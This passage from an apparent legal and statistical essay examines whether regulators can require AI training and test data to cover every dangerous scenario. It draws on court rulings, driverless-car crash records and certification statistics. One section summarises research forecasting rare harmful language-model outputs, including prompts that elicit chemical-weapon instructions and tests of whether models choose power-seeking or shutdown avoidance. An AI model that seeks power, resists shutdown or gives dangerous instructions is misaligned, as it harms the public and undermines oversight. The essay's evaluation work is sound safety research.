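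On a milder reading, "relevant" covers only what a careful analysis would have identified. This excludes such events, but the law then no longer requires full coverage. On the strict reading, the developer was in breach from the start because of the interfering beams, and could not have known it. The argument from impossibility therefore applies only to the strict reading.

### Narrowing the domain or staying off the market

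Even on the strict reading, a provider can comply, because nobody has to sell robot mowers. A provider whose data cannot cover open gardens can design its mower for a locked sports ground, and if its data cannot cover that either, it can stay off the market. This argument resembles Gardner's remark about dynamite, in that the provider could have chosen a less dangerous activity.

Narrowing the domain reduces the number of combinations. If the sports ground fixes six of the ten factors, the remaining four have 5⁴ = 625 combinations, which a tester could run in under eleven hours at one a minute. Change is also easier to manage, because the operator controls the site. But a child may still climb the fence, and something nobody has thought of may happen on the pitch. The provider can make such events rarer, but it can be sure of not breaching the duty only if it stays off the market.

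For systems that work among the public, a strict full-coverage duty would therefore amount to a ban. *Fedesa* shows that the EU can ban a product despite heavy losses to business, but a ban may also harm the public. Suppose buses with human drivers seriously injure ten people per 100 million kilometres, while driverless buses would seriously injure four, one of them in a scenario nobody had listed. If the law keeps the driverless buses off the road because of that scenario, six more people are seriously injured over the same distance.

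If driverless buses injured fifteen people, or if nobody had good evidence of how many they would injure, the provider's inability to cover city streets in its data would be a good reason to ban them there. The full-coverage duty is weak because it requires the ban regardless of how many people the buses would injure or how good the evidence is. Under the proportionality principle, its defenders would have to explain why a milder measure, such as a limited trial with a safety driver on board, would not be enough. They would also have to reconcile the duty with the Commission's aims in 2020, which included promoting the use of AI.

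The duty is not impossible to obey, because a provider can comply by staying out of the market. This doesn't show that the duty is a good one, since a legislator who wants to ban a kind of system can do so openly and give reasons.

### Full coverage as an aim

A legislator could also keep full coverage as the official aim and punish only a lack of effort. The Court of Justice approved a similar arrangement in *UPC Telekabel Wien GmbH v Constantin Film Verleih GmbH* (2014). Two film companies wanted an Austrian internet provider to block a website that offered their films without permission. An Austrian appeal court held that the provider had to ensure that access was blocked but must remain free to choose how. The provider objected that users could get around any block.

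The Court accepted that it might be impossible to end the infringements completely. It still allowed this type of order because the provider could avoid a penalty by proving that it had taken all reasonable measures. Legal certainty required that the provider be able to make this case before a court imposed any penalty. The measures also had to prevent access, or at least make it difficult and seriously discourage users.

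Formally, the provider had to achieve a result, but the defence made this much closer to a duty of conduct, with the burden of proof on the provider. A coverage duty could take the same form, although the comparison is imperfect because the order concerned one known website and anyone could check whether the block worked. Even so, *CJEU in UPC Telekabel Wien*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary, criticised the ruling, describing it in the subtitle as a legal order "to do the impossible". It said the ruling's main deficiency was its lack of guidelines on proportionality and warned of fragmentation. The lack of guidance would be worse for coverage, because the authorities would first have to agree on what to look for.

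Fuller was sceptical of lawmakers who set unreachable standards to encourage effort. A good teacher can ask for more than pupils can achieve and then congratulate them on what they managed. An official enforcing an unreachable legal standard must either punish people who did their best or overlook a breach, which weakens respect for the law. Fuller distinguished a morality of aspiration, which concerns the pursuit of excellence, from a morality of duty, which sets the minimum that society needs. Covering every danger fits the morality of aspiration much better.

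The official's dilemma also allows selective enforcement. If the law demands full coverage but the authority is lenient in practice, the authority can find a breach at almost any company it investigates. After an accident, it only has to point to the missing scenario. Writing the defence of reasonable effort into the law, as in the Austrian case, removes most of this danger. Some remains, because the authority still decides how much effort is reasonable and may judge an unpopular company more harshly.

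Rewarding effort also encourages paper compliance, in which companies produce evidence of work that does little for safety. The mower's developer could generate 10,000 simulated scenes of adults standing in bright sunshine and describe them in a long report. A few days spent watching toddlers in real gardens might reveal more dangers and fill only two pages. One remedy, suggested by the Court's demand for effective measures, is for an independent tester to test the mower in scenarios that the developer has not seen and record how often it fails to stop. Failures in ordinary situations would be evidence that the developer had searched poorly for dangers, however long its report was.

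### What the law can still demand

The argument from impossibility holds against a rule that punishes a provider for missing any scenario that later proves dangerous, even one nobody could have found, because the provider could be sure of complying only by leaving the market. It does not hold against a rule that requires covering every item on a stated list. If a regulator names forty scenarios for robot mowers and specifies the ranges of values to test and the steps between them, a developer can run them all and prove that it has done so. A duty of result is fair here, and the authority does not have to debate whether the developer made enough effort.

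For dangers outside the list, the law can impose a duty of conduct to search for further scenarios and act on the findings. Strict liability for injuries can exist alongside both duties, since an injured child can be compensated even if nobody predicted the accident.

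## How much danger can remain in untested situations

A robot mower that passes every test on a regulator's list may still injure a child in a situation that nobody tested. If the tests meet certain conditions, statisticians can calculate an upper limit on this danger, but the limit is often higher than people would expect from a perfect test record.

### A perfect test record

Suppose a tester picks 300 gardens at random and puts a child-sized dummy in front of the mower in each, and the mower stops every time. The mower could still fail in some share *p* of such encounters. It would then pass one trial with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in another, it would pass all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A mower that fails once in 100 encounters would pass all 300 trials with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent.

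By convention, the tester rules out any failure rate so high that *n* trials without a failure would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate not ruled out, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and after 3,000, below 0.1 per cent.

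The confidence level describes how reliable the method is. A tester who uses this method has at most a one-in-twenty chance of approving a mower whose failure rate is 1 per cent or more. This does not mean that this particular mower has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough, because that chance also depends on how good such mowers usually are.

A limit of 1 per cent may still allow many accidents. If 100,000 mowers each meet a child once a summer, there could be almost 1,000 failures a year even if the mower passed all 300 trials. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and the tester would need about 474 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent. The 45 tests that cover every pair of conditions give no such limit, because the developer constructs those combinations instead of drawing them at random from real gardens.

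### From test miles to driverless fleets

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

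The 275 million miles were a minimum, because real cars sometimes crash. If driverless cars caused 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, a fleet would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

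Fleets have since reached these distances. Google's project became the taxi company Waymo, which says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million three months earlier, so the fleet was adding nearly 4 million miles a week and must have passed 275 million in July. At that rate, it covers the 1.3 million miles of Google's early tests in less than three days.

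Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so it is not quite the demonstration that Kalra and Paddock described, but the evidence on that combined measure is strong. The company reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three crashes instead of 58. Even allowing for luck, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three extends only to about nine. An outside study points the same way for less serious crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

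Waymo gathered most of this evidence by carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that it would not exist before release, and a regulator who had required it beforehand would have kept the cars off the road. The figures also apply to a limited domain, since the human benchmark leaves out freeways and none of the cities has much snow.

### When past results stop applying

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and its result applies to the future only if the world and the system stay the same. Suppose the tester runs the 300 trials in only ten gardens, 30 in each, and the mower's behaviour depends entirely on the garden. The mower then passes or fails all 30 trials in a garden, so the tester has effectively run only ten trials. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent.

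Developers can also weaken the evidence by repeating the test with new versions. A mower that fails in 1 per cent of encounters has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials. If a developer submits 20 equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. A certificate that mentions only the successful version would be misleading, so the regulator needs to know about every attempt.

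The gardens where a mower works can change after its trials, such as when gardeners let the grass grow long in spring or parents buy a new kind of crawling toy. The trial results remain accurate for the earlier conditions, but nobody can tell from them how the mower will behave in the new ones. With language models, people may change the inputs on purpose, because someone who wants a harmful answer will keep rewording the question until the model gives one.

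The system itself changes with every software update. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, pointed out that any change to a model may improve some results and worsen others, and only a new statistical test can measure the effect. At its recent pace, Waymo's fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles with one version of its software. Starting again from zero after each update would be too strict, since a small correction to the parking software invalidates very little of the earlier evidence. But the rule of three can't be used to decide how much of that evidence still counts, so engineers have to judge.

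Events in California show how these problems can occur together. On 11 November 2026, the state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure, and in a separate incident a car had tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had led the company to pause its freeway service and make corrections before gradually resuming service from late July. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

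Waymo's good crash record is compatible with the ban. The record compares Waymo with human drivers on city streets, where freeway closures don't arise. Even a record that included freeways could look good despite repeated mistakes in one uncommon situation. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the accumulated miles.

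### Estimating the share of new situations

A regulator may also want to know how often a system will meet a type of situation that is missing from the developer's records. The British mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for such estimates while breaking codes in the Second World War. The developer sorts the recorded events into types, counts the types that occurred exactly once, and divides that count by the total number of events. The result is the approximate chance that the next event will be of a type not yet recorded.

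The reason becomes clear if we remove one event from the record and check whether its type still appears among the others. It does if the type occurred at least twice, but if the type occurred only once, the removed event would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. If we repeat this for each event, the number of "new" events equals the number of types seen once.

The same result follows from probabilities. If type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all events, the chance that the *n*th event is the first of its type is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. The expected number of types seen exactly once in *n* events is *n* times that chance, or the sum of *n* × *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. This relationship holds regardless of how many types exist or how common each one is.

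In an invented example, a mower manufacturer records 10,000 hazardous encounters, and 120 types of encounter appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 120 ÷ 10,000 = 1.2 per cent, so about 12 of the next 1,000 hazardous encounters will belong to types missing from the record.

The mower may handle many of these new encounters safely. Suppose it fails in 20 per cent of them but in only 0.1 per cent of the familiar ones. In a million hazardous encounters, 12,000 (1.2 per cent) would be of new types and cause 2,400 failures, while the other 988,000 would cause 988. The new types would therefore cause more than two-thirds of the failures. The Good-Turing estimate gives only the share of encounters that are of new types, so the manufacturer has to find the failure rates and how severe the injuries would be in other ways.

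Like coverage, the estimate also depends on how finely the manufacturer divides encounters into types. It approaches 100 per cent if the manufacturer records the child's position to the millimetre, because nearly every encounter is then unique, and falls to zero if the only types are "person" and "object". A regulator who wants to compare manufacturers therefore has to prescribe the types. The regulator also has to make sure manufacturers record hazardous encounters that end without an accident, because accidents alone would provide far too few records.

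### Many rare types

More data will quickly reduce the share of encounters with unseen types of hazard in some domains, but will hardly reduce it in others. For example, suppose rare hazards make up 1 per cent of all encounters in each of two domains. The first has 100 rare types, each occurring once in 10,000 encounters, and the second has 100,000 rare types, each occurring once in 10 million. The table gives the share of encounters in each domain that would still be of an unseen type.

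| Encounters recorded | 100 rare types | 100,000 rare types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 0.999% |
| 50,000 | 0.007% | 0.995% |

Second, a developer that records 50,000 encounters will discover about 500 rare types of hazard. Correcting the mower's behaviour for all of them would remove only 0.5% of the original danger from rare hazards. Halving that danger this way would take nearly seven million encounters.

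Events have a heavy tail when many rare types together make up a substantial share of them. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, has warned that surprises on the road may follow this pattern. In a domain with a heavy tail, a developer can fix each problem as it appears and still meet new ones at almost the same rate, so a long list of corrected faults is weak evidence of safety.

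The number of types seen once helps distinguish the two places. After 50,000 encounters, the developer in the first place would expect only three or four such types among the rare hazards, while the developer in the second would expect nearly 500. If the Good-Turing estimate stays level as the record grows, collecting more examples is a poor way to reduce the danger. A better approach is to find a safeguard that works for many types at once, such as the bumper sensor, or a correction for one type that also works for similar ones.

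### Random samples and scenario lists

Nessler and colleagues, from Austrian research institutes and the testing company TÜV Austria, want statistical tests to be the core of AI certification. In a position paper, they criticised the draft AI Act for requiring extensive documentation without setting any testable level of quality. They proposed that a developer define the domain precisely enough for someone else to draw random examples from it, set minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and then test the finished model on a fresh random sample.

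*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes TÜV Austria's framework, which turns this into an audit procedure. The developer must describe the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for inputs, and how to draw the sample. For the mower, the instructions might be to pick a customer's address at random, then a random hour in the mowing season, and to record the camera's images. Testers may read such instructions slightly differently, so the framework relies on the understanding of an "average informed user", a standard modelled on the average consumer in product liability law.

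Sample size matters as much as the score. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that must be right in more than 90 per cent of cases and scores 94 per cent in the test. If the test has 100 cases, a system that only just misses the requirement would do at least this well about 12 per cent of the time, so the result is not convincing. With 200 cases, that chance falls to about 3 per cent, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the system passes.

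Random sampling has a clear advantage over a scenario list because it doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. If 5 per cent of gardens contain something that no expert thought of, about 5 per cent of the sample will contain it too. Sampling also gives a failure rate for the whole domain, whereas a developer whose mower passes 38 of 40 listed scenarios knows little about how often it will fail in use.

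The main weakness of representative sampling is that it may miss rare and severe events altogether. A mower that hits every child it encounters at dusk could get a perfect score. If such encounters make up 0.01 per cent of its use, a tester would need about three million random samples to collect 300 of them, but could stage 300 trials with a dummy by using a list of scenarios. Random sampling therefore leaves out most improbable dangers, even though no one has decided that they are unrealistic or that the injuries would be minor.

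Both papers recognise that a simple random sample may not be enough. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a system that inspects metal parts, of which 80 per cent are blue and 20 per cent red. It can judge 80 per cent of randomly chosen parts correctly while getting every red one wrong. If the tester draws equal numbers of each colour, the system must get at least 60 per cent of the red parts right to reach the same overall score. Nessler and colleagues also allow testers to draw more examples from critical regions, provided they adjust the calculation and justify it mathematically. But someone has to identify the critical regions first, so testing still depends on the scenario list and on what people can foresee.

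Nessler and colleagues also reject fixed test sets, because developers learn what is in them and information about the answers leaks into training. This is a serious objection to a public list of forty mower scenarios with exact values. A regulator could address it by publishing the ranges, such as a child 0.5 to 5 metres ahead, and choosing the exact values at random on the day of the test. Developers could then prepare for the scenario without knowing them in advance.

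They criticize rules on training data more harshly, calling any direct restriction on the design of the training set "at best futile and at worst counterproductive", because some examples influence a model more than others and developers may need unusual mixtures to get good results. This argument is convincing against a rule that treats broad training data as proof of safety, and so against relying on the Commission's 2020 sentence alone. It is less convincing against a modest duty to include known dangers in training, which would leave developers free to add any other data. TÜV Austria sells certificates based on this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal, though the statistical reasoning is standard.

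Neither paper presents random sampling as a defence against deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for inputs that make a system fail, and these may be extremely rare in normal use or lie outside the domain.

### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Developers typically test language models on hundreds or thousands of prompts (the texts that users enter), but users may send billions a day. If 1,000 random prompts produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (the 95 per cent upper bound from the rule of three), or 3,000 dangerous answers per million prompts.

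A pass-or-fail result gives little information about how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a given prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it had not yet done so. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set of prompts.

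To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. The statistics of extreme values suggests that the highest scores will rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. They compared this method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores and therefore gives less weight to the extremes.

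The team, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried this on versions of its Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. The team used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one in 72 per cent of cases, and in 86 per cent when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

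A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some errors were much larger, bringing the average to a factor of about 50. Most of the true probabilities were tiny, so even large relative errors were small in absolute terms. To save computing time, most experiments measured only the probability of one specific harmful answer, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

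Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They gave it multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no set of instructions in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the average error was 14 points. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

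Small probabilities add up over many prompts. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63 per cent, even though no single prompt looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data. When a harm would be serious even if it happened only once, a regulator should therefore ask for the forecast total risk over the expected number of uses as well as the score of the worst prompt.

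The experiments covered sets at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, but real use may be millions of times larger. The small and large sets also came from the same source. The experiments did not include users who adapt their prompts to the model's answers, or new uses that appear after release.

The same idea could work for physical machines. Testers learn more by recording how far from the dummy the mower stopped than by recording only that it stopped, because repeated near misses suggest that a collision will happen. But near misses can reveal only dangers that the tests come close to triggering. If two mowers' infrared beams interfere with each other, a tester who always runs one mower at a time will measure safe distances in every trial.

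## Recognisable risks and what a developer should have known

The German proposal would excuse a developer for leaving out a dangerous scenario that was not recognisable. It does not specify who must be able to recognise the danger, what they should have read or how hard they must have looked.

### Four readings of "recognisable"

Suppose that four dangers exist on the day the robot mower goes on sale:

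- The developer's own testers have noted that the mower sometimes fails to stop for children in grey jackets.
- Nobody at the company has thought of a child crawling out from behind a hedge, although any competent mower engineer would.
- An optics journal has reported that low sun on wet grass dazzles the type of camera the mower uses. The developer has not read the article, and neither have most of its competitors.
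- The mower mistakes a certain striped sleepsuit for tall grass. Nobody knows this yet, but a trial with a few hundred items of children's clothing would show it.

Which of these the developer has to cover depends on how the law reads "recognisable".

| Reading | What counts as recognisable | Danger it adds | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | What the developer knew | Grey jackets | Internal records and witnesses |
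| Competent anticipation | What a competent developer would have anticipated | The child behind the hedge | Expert opinion on good practice |
| Published knowledge | What accessible publications contained | Low sun on wet grass | The article and its date |
| Diligent search | What a thorough search would have found | The striped sleepsuit | A reconstruction of the search |

In the table, each reading includes those above it, but a legislator would have to write that into the rule. The testers' notes on grey jackets are unpublished, so a rule that mentioned only published knowledge would let the developer ignore its own test results.

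Competent anticipation covers the risks that a competent person in the developer's position should have anticipated, whether or not the developer did. This is roughly what lawyers mean by "reasonably foreseeable". Article 9 of the AI Act combines this standard with actual knowledge by referring to known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The German word *erkennbar* covers more than the risks the developer actually knew about, but it is compatible with any of the other three readings.

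### Foreseeable misuse

Engineers already make a similar distinction when they decide which kinds of misuse to design for. ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, and ISO 14971, the standard for managing medical device risks, both use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It means use that the maker did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Examples in ISO 12100 include carelessness, taking the easiest way to do a job, reflex reactions when a machine malfunctions, and the behaviour of children. ISO 14971 adds that the misuse may be deliberate and that the users may be laypeople.

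A manufacturer can readily predict that an owner will mow in the evening although the manual forbids it, or that a child will run after the mower. It probably can't readily predict that an owner will turn the mower upside down to shred vegetables. The test is what a competent manufacturer would have anticipated, so it is no excuse that the manufacturer never thought of evening mowing.

These definitions work well for conventional machines, whose response to a given misuse is fairly easy to work out. A learned model may respond unpredictably even when people behave predictably. Parents will certainly dress infants in striped sleepsuits, but no engineer could tell from the mower's design that it would classify one pattern as grass. ISO 14971 covers somewhat more, because it also requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards in normal and fault conditions, and to consider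 the sequences of events that could lead from a hazard to a dangerous situation. But even a manufacturer that worked through such a sequence on paper would need trials to learn how the model classifies the sleepsuit.

### Defects that nobody could discover

EU product liability law expects producers to do more than foresee the risks a competent producer would foresee. A 1985 directive makes them strictly liable for defects, but under the "development risk defence" they can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale was not enough to discover the defect.

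In 1997 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a producer has to show that even the most advanced knowledge would not have revealed the defect. The usual precautions in the industry and the producer's own knowledge are not decisive. The advanced knowledge must have been accessible at the time, but the Court left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. If a small Korean gardening journal had described the glare from wet grass a month before the mower went on sale in Germany, a court might well find that the article was not accessible to a German manufacturer.

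The case arose because the test in a British statute was whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered" the defect. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence or, in the terms used here, replaced published knowledge with competent anticipation. The Court dismissed the action because the Commission had not cited any British judgment that read the clause in this way, and the statute itself required judges to follow the directive. Two texts that seem to set different standards may therefore lead to the same result, depending on how courts apply them.

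The defence also bears on how diligently a developer must search for defects, since it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available. No journal has mentioned the striped sleepsuit, but a developer with a mower and a box of children's clothes could have found the fault using methods known across the industry. On a strict view, the defence fails whenever an ordinary test can reproduce the fault after the accident. A manufacturer would answer that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, and that the company had no reason to try this one. The 1997 judgment does not resolve the point, because it concerned the wording of a statute rather than a particular defect.

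The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and keeps the defence, but the relevant knowledge may now be what was known while the product remained within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates to its mowers has such control, so it may have to keep up with what others learn after the sale.

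Foreseeability also helps to decide whether a product is defective. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. It is debatable whether this includes a neighbour's mower whose infrared beam interferes with the owner's, because the neighbours do not really use their mowers together.

Under the new directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the injury in question, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. If a duty to cover dangerous situations in training and test data counted as such a requirement, leaving out a scenario could help an injured child win compensation and also expose the manufacturer to a fine.

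Member states may exclude the development risk defence. They can keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, but new ones must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, listed nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Some of them make exceptions. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Germany excludes products of genetic engineering, and Hungary limits the defence for medicines. Finland has never adopted the defence, and its draft law of February 2026 would not change that (CMS, 2026). A Finnish family could therefore win compensation for an accident nobody could have foreseen, while a German family with the same mower might lose.

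By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, so this may still change. The consultation on the Law Commission's *Product liability* project, open until 14 January 2027, proposes that British law should cover software and AI systems and keep its existing defences, with updates for digital products.

Legislators should be cautious about copying this standard into a coverage duty. As with strict liability, a test that is fair for compensation may be too harsh for fines.

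### How precisely someone must foresee an event

All four readings leave open how much detail of a risk a person has to recognise. Courts have long struggled with this question, and two British judgments from the same year show how much the outcome depends on how the risk is described.

One November evening in 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole unattended under a canvas tent. They had put out paraffin lamps to warn traffic. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle took one of the lamps to explore the hole. By his own account, the younger boy stumbled over the lamp and knocked it in. Some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, sending a flame about 30 feet high. The boy fell into the manhole and was severely burned.

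The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim because the experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled in his favour. Anyone could have foreseen that a child playing with the lamps might burn himself, and the surprising way this boy was burned was no defence. Lord Reid, one of the judges, described the lamp as a "known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably.

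Nine months later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Someone in a factory had accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide salt at 800 degrees Celsius. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years without anyone suspecting they were dangerous. Everyone did know that a falling object could splash the liquid, so the injured man argued that the eruption was only a larger splash. The judges disagreed, because a chemical change below the surface had caused the eruption, whereas a splash would have reached no further than about a foot from the bath.

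Whether the two accidents were foreseeable depends on how broadly we describe them. A child burning himself with a lamp was foreseeable, and so was hot liquid leaving the bath after something fell in. Paraffin vapour exploding in a manhole was not foreseeable, nor was asbestos cement releasing water at high temperature. The judges chose the broad description for the boy's accident and the narrow one for the factory worker's.

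One way to reconcile the judgments is to compare the precautions. A watchman at the manhole would have prevented both an ordinary burn and the explosion, but keeping people a foot away from the bath would have protected them only from splashes. This explanation is incomplete, because fixing the cover in place would have prevented both a splash and an eruption.

For a coverage duty, the broad description suits most learned systems better. Once "a small child ahead at dusk" is recognisable, the developer should not be able to argue that nobody foresaw the grey jacket or the odd internal reason why the model failed to respond to the child. Like the lamp, a learned model is a known source of danger that can behave unpredictably. But the description can also be too broad. If the foreseeable event is "someone gets hurt by the blade", every mower accident was recognisable and the German limit excludes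 nothing.

Testers also need details, because a test that puts a child in front of a mower must specify the child's size. A rule could base recognisability on a scenario's functional description, in ordinary words, and then require the developer to vary the clothing, light and distance within that scenario. The rule would have to fix the description in advance, whereas the British judges could choose one after the accident, when they knew what had gone wrong. In the Edinburgh case, they already knew that the workers had been careless.

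### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

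The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 350 feet away. Even within the braking limits Uber had set, it could have stopped in roughly 135 feet. But the software kept switching her label between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane.

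The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Concerned about false alarms, Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking by one second in such cases and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

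According to the investigators, the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber could have argued that such pedestrians were unusual at this spot, since signs told people not to cross there and records showed no injured pedestrians in the previous ten years. But the strip between the carriageways had brickwork that looked like a footpath, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for this. The NTSB concluded that developers who test in cities should anticipate such pedestrians.

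The scenario was therefore recognisable on every reading, including actual knowledge, as long as the company's knowledge includes what its trainers and operators knew. If only what the software designers knew counted, Uber might have argued that it was unaware of the risk. A rule based on actual knowledge would have to count what trainers and operators know as well, or a company would benefit from not sharing information between departments.

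More training data might not have saved the woman. The system could recognise pedestrians, and the fleet had already encountered people crossing in the middle of the road. The problem was what the software assumed about where people walk and how it handled a change in an object's label. A test with a pedestrian on foot might also have missed the problem, because the software could sometimes predict such a crossing if it identified the person correctly throughout. It failed here because the woman was pushing a bicycle, which is not unusual.

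A staged test with a bicycle was feasible. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the scene on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle and the same model of Volvo, using the manufacturer's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during its own tests. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber later kept Volvo's braking active, allowed for jaywalkers in its predictions and made the software retain an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

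### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The crash of 2 October 2023 is a harder case. A human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. As Fortune (2024) reported, the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car then started to pull over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

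Cruise commissioned a technical investigation from the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a separate report on the company's conduct. Smith (2024), a legal scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's clients include Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and that the report describes internal discussions at Cruise at length but none at General Motors. Neither report is as independent as the NTSB's, although Exponent's findings are unfavourable to Cruise.

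Few people would have put "another car throws a pedestrian under ours, and we then pull over" on a list of scenarios. The part that made the accident so much worse is easier to foresee. A car that pulls over after a minor bump clears the road, but after hitting a person it may drag them along. Most human drivers know to find out where the person is before moving the car.

A search method that begins with the car's own actions is more likely to find this danger than one that begins with events in traffic. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed one such method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The analyst lists every action a controller can take, then asks when harm could follow if the controller takes the action, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, stops it too soon or continues it too long. Asking when pulling over after a collision could do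 harm soon leads the analyst to consider people lying beside or under the car, without having to imagine how they got there.

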